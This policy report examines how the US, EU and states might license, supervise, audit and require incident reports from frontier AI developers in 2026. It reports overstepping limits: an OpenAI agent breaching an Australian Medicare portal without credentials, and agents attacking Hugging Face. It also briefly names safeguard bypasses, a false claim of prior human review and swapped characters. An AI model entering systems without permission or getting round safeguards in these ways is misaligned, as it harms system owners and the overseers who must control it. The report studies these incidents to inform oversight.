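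The evidence for the label is good but thin, consisting mainly of one export order and one delayed launch. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, since it sells to the government and might have wanted defenders to try the model first. But the company also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), which suggests reluctance. If a developer declined a request and launched without suffering for it, that would be strong evidence against Conner, but this happened in neither case.

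Campus Technology identifies other means of pressure, such as government purchasing, research funding and classified work. These affect the largest developers most. A small company with no government customers could refuse the review more easily, so it may be optional for a start-up but in practice a licence for OpenAI.

For the government, one advantage of an informal licence is that courts can't block it as easily as a formal one. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no statute behind it. If the government only makes a request, a judge has nothing to block, so the state gets much of the benefit of a licence without having to justify a refusal.

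### Proposals for a statute

Calls for a formal licence predate the present dispute. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September, but Congress did not create one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed much lighter duties, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

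Representative Pramila Jayapal offered the most extensive version in October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework not yet introduced as a bill, borrows from the charters that national banks need to operate. Under the plan, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Each charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.

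The comparison with banks fails on the most important point, which is how charters are granted. A specialist regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, grants national bank charters under general rules. Congress can vote on a company for any reason or none, has no deadline, and can be lobbied by the company's competitors, so a developer would not know how to earn a charter. Giving all charter decisions to the new authority, with written criteria, would fix this. The framework also does not define "AI company".

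Other proposals regulate the company without requiring it to hold a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make developers of the most powerful models publish a detailed safety plan if they had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Officials can check revenue more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. Duties on the company also continue between launches, when its staff may already be using the next model. But a company's size is of little help in judging whether its next release is safe.

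Anthropic's draft bill would place duties on developers and give the government a narrow power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

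Such a law would have prevented Commerce from stopping Fable 5 by letter, which benefits Anthropic. But the requirement to persuade a judge protects every developer, and the published trigger is much clearer than the one in the executive order. The test may be hard to meet in time, because a new model's ability to find software flaws can be alarming well before anyone can show that it will probably cause a billion dollars of damage.

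In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader power for the government to block unsafe models, in a draft bill that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats in January. Most bills need 60 votes there, however, and the president can veto them. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, charters and liability, according to National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power over models, may have a better chance.

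### Supervision after release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without approval, subject to supervision afterwards. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same number as in the Sanders and Casar bill. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests of the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

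The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the maximum is 1.2 billion. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

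The Act therefore has a public trigger, a named authority and independent review. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, but delay harms the developer less than it would under a licence because the model is normally on sale during the investigation.

### Liability instead of permission

Under a liability rule, the developer decides when to release a model and pays if the model causes harm. Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would let victims sue a developer when its AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review. The draft would leave state laws in place. A Senate bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy would also create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). States can also sue under existing laws, as California has done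 against OpenAI.

The Hugging Face attack shows the appeal of this approach. A person who broke into those servers would have committed a crime, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim its losses from the developer even if no regulator had foreseen the problem. Liability also covers internal testing, which a release licence does not. But many hacking laws depend on intent, and a court would have to decide how to apply them when the developer did not intend the attack.

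Responsibility is harder to assign when another business builds an application on the model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it. He also doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history. Liability works best for harms that are common enough to insure and small enough for a developer to pay for. It does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, because the damages an executive has to consider are limited to what the company has.

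### One model under three systems

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model that can break into well-protected software, and the model is ready for outside testing on day 0. The American column below assumes that the NSA Director takes ten days and that public release comes 12 days after trusted partners get access, the time between GPT-5.6's preview and the reported green light. The licence is illustrative and has a 30-day deadline. No bill in Congress sets out this timetable.

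| Day | US framework | Illustrative statutory licence | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer may ask whether its model is likely to qualify | A published threshold tells the developer to apply | The developer notifies the Commission that training will pass 10^25 operations |
| 0 | The developer chooses to submit the model | The developer files its application with independent test results | The developer completes its own safety work and releases the model |
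| 10 | The NSA Director designates the model, and up to 30 days of access begin | The regulator asks for one further test | Customers are using the model |
| 30 | Testing continues | The regulator approves the model but limits its cyber functions to vetted defenders for 90 days, with written reasons | A researcher reports a way around the safeguards, and the Commission asks for documents |
| 40 | Access ends and trusted partners receive the model | Customers are using the model, and a court is considering the developer's appeal against the limit | The Commission decides to test the model |
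| 52 | The public receives the model, if officials have no objection | The court rules on the appeal | Testing continues, and the developer may fix the problem itself |
| 120 | No further step in the order | The limit ends unless the regulator justifies an extension | The Commission can require restrictions if it has found a serious risk |

If the model is harmless, Europe's system delays the developer least, and the licence delays it by 30 days, which it could plan for. The American framework takes longest in this example, though the developer could legally leave it at any point. If the model is as dangerous as its test results suggest, the slower systems are better because they give defenders time to repair their software before the model is released. Under Europe's system, customers have had the model for a month before anyone tells the Commission about the weakness.

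This comparison supports licensing only a few models, rather than the whole industry. Giving companies a head start is valuable when a model can find flaws faster than they can repair them, and most models cannot. Congress could set a high, published threshold for the release licence, put continuing duties on large developers to cover internal use, and leave everything else to supervision and liability. The case for requiring permission before release is strongest for open weights, because the European power to withdraw a model cannot recall weights that have already been published.

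### The objections to licensing

A licence can protect large companies from small competitors. Established developers already have security teams and contacts in government, as Campus Technology points out, while a new company must pay for both before it earns anything. Nolan reports that some critics also fear the August framework will steer customers to "government-approved" closed models. Exempting companies with low revenue would solve much of this problem, but it would let a small company release a very dangerous model. A better design would apply the same capability threshold to everyone and have the state pay for small applicants' tests.

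Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the August framework and sent joint comments. They asked officials not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a product, and the White House agreed. That request is innocent enough, and regulators need advice from people who understand the models, but competitors and the public could not comment or check what else the three companies had requested. An agency making rules under a statute would normally have to publish a draft and answer objections to it.

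Officials have a reason to keep the cyber benchmark secret, since detailed tests could help attackers improve their own models. This justifies hiding the test details but not the standard. The NSA could announce that a model qualifies if it can take over a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the particular networks and flaws secret. The senators followed the same principle when they requested a public answer with a classified annex.

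The constitutional objection is that a licence to publish resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. American courts are very suspicious of such bans. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program abroad, and a federal district court agreed that its source code was speech. The later appeal left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to accept a licence requirement for releasing a model if the licensing process has proper procedures, but to be much stricter if the government classified AI research.

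*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licence for weights while their First Amendment status remains unclear. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban and bear the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft bill is already similar in that Commerce would have to convince a judge. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that under any review before release, an administration might approve a model only if it gave politically welcome answers. The same safeguards would help with this, but a judge could strike down such a condition only if the regulator had to put its conditions in writing.

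The objection about open and foreign models is the hardest for supporters of licensing to answer. Chinese laboratories are now the usual source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The five senators warned that businesses and governments may adopt foreign models if American ones become slow or unreliable to obtain. An American licence could apply to domestic developers before they publish weights, and to cloud companies that sell access to foreign models in the United States, but it could not stop someone from downloading a Chinese model and running it on a private computer. The delay a licence imposes is therefore easiest to justify while the American model is well ahead, because once an equally capable model is free to download, holding back the American one mostly deprives defenders of it.

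## What should developers and governments have to tell each other?

Developers and governments each have information that the other needs. Officials need to know what a model can do before they license it or order it stopped, and developers need to be told what the thresholds are so they can stay below them. Much of this information is now shared voluntarily or not at all.

### What each side needs

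| Information | Who needs it | How it travels now |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do before its release | Government | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Incidents in which a model does harm or escapes control | Government | State law, for the gravest incidents |
| Theft of a model's weights | Government | California law, if someone dies or is hurt |
| Computing power used to automate AI research | Government | No duty yet, though California's expert panel has proposed one |
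| Threat intelligence, meaning warnings about hackers and spies | Developer | No settled channel; a federal sharing centre is planned |
| Results of the government's tests | Developer | Testing agreements |
| Thresholds by which officials will judge a model | Developer | Partly secret |

Computing power is on the list because a company whose models write code and run experiments could improve its next model much faster than outsiders expect. CalMatters reports that California's panel wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use this way, and wants the government to be able to limit the practice. This computing power is easier to measure than a model's contribution to research, but a law would have to define which uses count. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug is automating AI development in a small way, and a company that counted such work would report a much larger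 figure than one that didn't.

Officials also need to know about models that companies have not released. Rosen and O'Brien want the NSA to consider these models too. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a think tank's response, they point out that companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some.

Developers also need warnings that only an intelligence agency can give, such as when a foreign service is trying to recruit their staff. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is supposed to set up an AI information-sharing centre with private companies. In November 2026, WilmerHale still expected lawmakers to ask about the centre's progress. The June executive order created a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, but it deals with software flaws and how to fix them.

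Developers know least about thresholds. The cyber benchmark is classified, and in August senators were still asking which laws allow officials to restrict a model, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five large American developers now let the government test models before release.

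CAISI says developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Testing can happen in classified environments and include experts from other agencies. CAISI can also test a model again after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released.

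That total doesn't show how often a test changed a product, but SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes one case. Testers got past the safeguards on an Anthropic model by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. This is the best argument for voluntary testing, because the developer gets free expert help and has a reason to come back.

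The announcement mentions no power to block a release and no plan to publish results, and it describes any product improvements as voluntary. A developer could receive an alarming result and release the model the next day without telling its customers. The centre's position is also weak because no statute establishes it. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. A company that hands over an unprotected model has reason to care whether the people receiving it are chosen for political reasons.

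Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement with developers and cannot stop a release, but it publishes more. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts and successes and described the test's weaknesses. Customers and other governments can use such findings, and a developer that calls its model harmless has to explain them. AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill, because a developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model. CAISI could publish results in the same form, after giving the developer a few days to identify trade secrets, but this would be safer if the developer also had a legal duty to provide access.

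MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Developers would also generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, which would turn a duty to share information into something close to a licence. Congress could require developers to provide the access and information without requiring them to follow the recommendations.

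### Reporting duties in California, New York and Europe

California's main law on incident reports is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and it has three reporting deadlines:

- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
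- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The law sets no fine for smaller developers.

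The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. It has four parts:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

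If a spy copied the weights of the best American model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it, because nobody would have been hurt yet. California's panel proposes widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline to 48 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reports "without undue delay". The European Commission can also send a developer a binding request for information, under enforcement powers it gained in August. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong answer. The Commission can therefore ask about a problem that the developer has not recognised as an incident, which SB 53 does not let California do.

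Congress has not yet passed such a law. On 29 October Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced a request to five frontier developers, according to Targeted News Service. House Democratic committee leaders asked them to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review. Misalignment means that a system acts against its developer's intentions. The request covers far more than SB 53 does, and perhaps too much, since agents often ignore small instructions. It has no legal force, but the committee leaders who made it will have subpoena power from January.

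The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would exclude unreleased models and incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from adding new incident-reporting duties, which could stop California from adopting the 48-hour deadline. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws.

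### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released.

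OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with other Australian sites as entirely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the health institute that the messages later revealed.

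Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. The review, which OpenAI had begun after the attack on Hugging Face in July, covered billions of agent runs. The released messages show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time, which is consistent with TechRadar's date. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after finding it.

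The table applies each reporting rule to the breach. Each date is when a report would have been due if the rule had applied and its reporting period had started on 11 August.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | No, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe occurred | 26 August | California |
| California panel's proposal, 48 hours | Only if lawmakers also widened the definition enough | 13 August | California |
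| RAISE Act, 72 hours | No, because it was not yet in force, and the breach was probably too minor | 14 August | New York |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 15 days | No, because this was an internal agent in a company test | 26 August | Homeland Security |
| House Democrats' request, 48 hours | Yes by its wording, but it came later and is not binding | 13 August | Congress |
| EU AI Act, no fixed number of days | Probably not | Without undue delay | European Commission |

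The fourth part of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, on deception, comes closest to covering the breach, but the agent got around the portal's controls, not OpenAI's. The breach also resembled one kind of catastrophic risk in the law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the required level. Cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have changed nothing unless the definition changed too.

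None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 allows California officials to pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. A better rule would give a developer 48 hours to warn the owner of any system its agent enters without permission, as well as the cybersecurity agency of the country concerned. Australia would then have known by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. During those weeks, anyone who found the same flaw could have used it without a password. Earlier notice would have let Services Australia fix the flaw sooner, although it would not have stopped the agent.

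The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email arrived. With the same delays, a warning on 13 August would have reached them on 22 August. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. A reporting duty needs a staffed address, and the message should make clear at once that the developer's own system caused the breach.

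The larger delay came before discovery, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten it. Such a deadline can even reward a company for not looking for incidents. In September, ten House members from both parties cited OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack when they warned against relying on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

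Lawmakers could start the reporting period when a developer should have known about an incident, but courts would then have to judge in hindsight what a company could have found among billions of runs. A duty to check is easier to apply. If a developer had to screen every run with internet access within seven days, OpenAI should have found the Medicare breach by 25 June and reported it by 27 June, 75 days sooner than it did. The screening would have to be automatic, and it would miss some incidents. To help with detection, Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt also proposes making agents carry an identity when they deal with critical systems. The owner of a website could then see whose agent was misbehaving and call the developer, unless the agent had hidden its identity.

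### What sharing can cost, and how to limit it

A developer that shares details of its training methods with the government may lose them to a competitor. California exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public records law, and it lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish. Developers must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The protection is weaker inside government, because officials may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and need only "strongly consider" the risks first. Recipients should have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the sender. Officials who handle the secrets should also have to wait before joining a rival developer.

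Leaks can do more damage than lost sales. If a government stores unreleased models without safeguards, foreign spies could find several companies' best work in one place. Testers can reduce this risk by using the model on secured machines without keeping a copy of its weights, and by ending their access on a fixed date. Incident reports can also describe unrepaired flaws, so publication should wait until the flaw is repaired or a set date arrives, whichever comes first. Without the date, an owner could keep the incident secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. The government should also have to report its own accidents, such as the test in which AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people.

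Reporting an incident can amount to admitting an offence. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines whether Australian criminal and privacy law applies when an AI system enters a computer without permission. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents in the same week that the state's panel called for faster reports. American companies cannot claim the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, though their employees can. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer to wait until every fact is certain, which is rarely possible within 48 hours.

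Reporting incidents in two stages would help. The developer would give the basic facts within 48 hours and could correct or complete them later, as SB 53 already permits. The law could also forbid prosecutors and plaintiffs to use the first report as evidence of liability if it was honest and on time. They could still use the developer's logs and the victim's own records, so the developer would not escape responsibility by reporting. A developer that concealed an incident would lose the protection.

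Developers have a different worry about the NSA, which would judge new models and has reportedly already used Mythos against Chinese networks. An agency that has a new model for 30 days, perhaps without the model's usual safeguards, could secretly collect software flaws for its own hackers to use. Theo Bearman, another of Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues, thinks the government should use models for defence during the test period, while making sure evaluators get the full 30 days for their own work. Defensive use is valuable if it lets a hospital or power company repair its systems before attackers get the same model, but finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

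An agreement that gives a government agency access to a developer's model for testing should limit use to that testing, plus any defensive work the developer has approved in writing. The testing team should be separate from the agency's hackers and report flaws to whoever can fix them. An inspector outside the agency could check the access logs, because the developer might not be allowed to see them in a classified facility. If the government wants the model for espionage or war, it can negotiate a contract for that purpose, as it did with Claude Gov.

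### Employees as a source of information

If a company chooses not to look for incidents or not to report them, its employees may be the only people who can tell the state. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and inform their directors every quarter.

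If an employee shows in court that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the California Legislature limited this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across evidence of a break-in is not covered, nor are contractors and former employees, whom California's panel wants to include.

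In the Medicare case, even a member of OpenAI's safety staff would have had little protection under SB 53 for contacting the Australian government in August, because the breach posed no catastrophic risk and that government is not on the law's list of authorities. California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force, might have covered a report to American officials that the company had broken the law. Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting anyone who works for a developer, in any role, who warns the owner of a system that the developer's agent has entered. To protect trade secrets, they could limit the warning to what the owner needs to secure the system.

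## Who should inspect the developers, and who chooses the inspectors?

Incident reports and employees' warnings reach the state only when somebody at the company notices a problem and passes it on. An inspector can test models, read logs and question staff to look for problems the company has missed. But under most of the arrangements American developers accepted in 2026, the developer picks the inspector and receives the findings.

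| Model of inspection | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners inside the firm | The firm, through fees, or taxpayers | The regulator and the firm's leaders, in confidence | The regulator, by binding order |
| Auditors hired by the firm | The firm | The firm's managers and board | The board |
| Auditors licensed and assigned by the state | Firms, preferably through a common fund | The state and the firm | The state |
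| Outside evaluators invited by the firm | Donors, the firm or both | The firm, then anyone the agreement allows | The firm, though the evaluator may be free to publish |

### Examiners inside the firm

Bank supervision is the best-developed example of government examiners working inside private companies. In the United States, the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. They read internal documents, question managers and list the weaknesses the bank must correct. Banks pay for this through fees. The findings stay confidential, partly because news of a weakness could make depositors withdraw their money. If a bank ignores the findings, the Comptroller can issue a binding order or impose a fine.

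This approach would suit frontier developers because much of the danger arises between launches. An examiner with access to OpenAI's monitoring could have asked in late May 2026 why its agents were using a message board, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. CAISSI, which tests models by agreement with developers, has no comparable right to enter a company.

But an examiner who finds a problem may still fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Because such findings are secret, outsiders usually learn that supervision failed only after the bank has collapsed.

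Government examiners would also be hard to recruit, since developers pay far more than the civil service. Fees could fund higher salaries, as they do at the Comptroller's office, which sets its own pay scales. Political pressure is a harder problem. Collin Burns's quick removal from CAISI showed that government inspectors, though independent of developers, may not be independent of the president.

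### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on auditors hired by the firm. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
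2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

The Accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The Accord leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

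The external auditor also judges a developer's controls against the developer's own intentions. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A developer that intended to check only one agent run in a thousand, and did so, could pass.

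The arrangement resembles the audit of a listed company's accounts, in which a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with false accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress also created a public board to inspect auditors, but the Accord has no such body.

The Accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer could therefore cite the Accord as evidence of what a careful company does. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

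The administration set the Accord's first deadlines when officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have held a first meeting of the board committee. The companies are due to choose their auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards. An auditor can still wait for the standards before starting work, but each developer will already know its auditor when it helps to write the standards.

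### Evaluators who come by invitation

In September Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period instead of testing a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. The likely candidates are small organisations, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the promises did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or who they would report to. In October OpenAI was still finalising its contracts.

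By then OpenAI had dismissed three employees, officially for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That would be damaging even if the dismissals were justified, because evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to explain where to look. California's SB 53 would not clearly protect staff who speak to outside evaluators, because it covers warnings only to certain people, and outside evaluators are not among them. A contract for embedded evaluators should name the subjects that any employee may discuss with them and forbid retaliation for doing so.

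Money is the other difficulty. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was unpaid, but it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Free credits are less of an inducement than a fee, because METR could not spend them on salaries. But the investigators still depended on the company under investigation for an expensive tool, which a less cooperative company could have refused to supply.

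Invited evaluators can often speak in public, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners. The day after the Accord, METR's president answered questions at a Senate subcommittee hearing, for which he had submitted written evidence on agent incidents (reproduced in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of the evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded research on AI risk. An evaluator could overstate a danger because it shares the movement's outlook, or understate one because it depends on a developer.

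### California's verifiers

California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisation, a private body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. As given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for these verifiers and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the verifier must reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

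The other law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether companies comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during an audit, but may do so as soon as it ends. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The best argument for the weaker rule is that there are few experts, and some might refuse to become auditors if that cut them off from the main employers in their field.

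Neither law requires developers to submit to an inspection. SB 813 expressly does not make inspection a condition of developing or selling a model, which may help explain why OpenAI supported it. The verifiers' annual reports to the agency and the legislature cover their methods, funding and governance, so the state can learn how a verifier works without learning what it found at a developer such as Anthropic. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a completed audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

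The proposals Newsom's administration released in November would change most of this. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors to developers. Assigning them would address a complaint from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

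Another of the November proposals would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. This could work against the other proposals, because it gives developers a reason to buy as little auditing as the law allows. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without that effect.

Other states are also legislating, including Illinois with SB 315, so a developer could have to pay for a separate audit in each. SB 813 addresses this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company has already prepared for substantially similar rules. A federal system would avoid the duplication altogether. In July, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules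 after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

Europe's AI Act lets the regulator choose the inspector. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

### Regulatory markets

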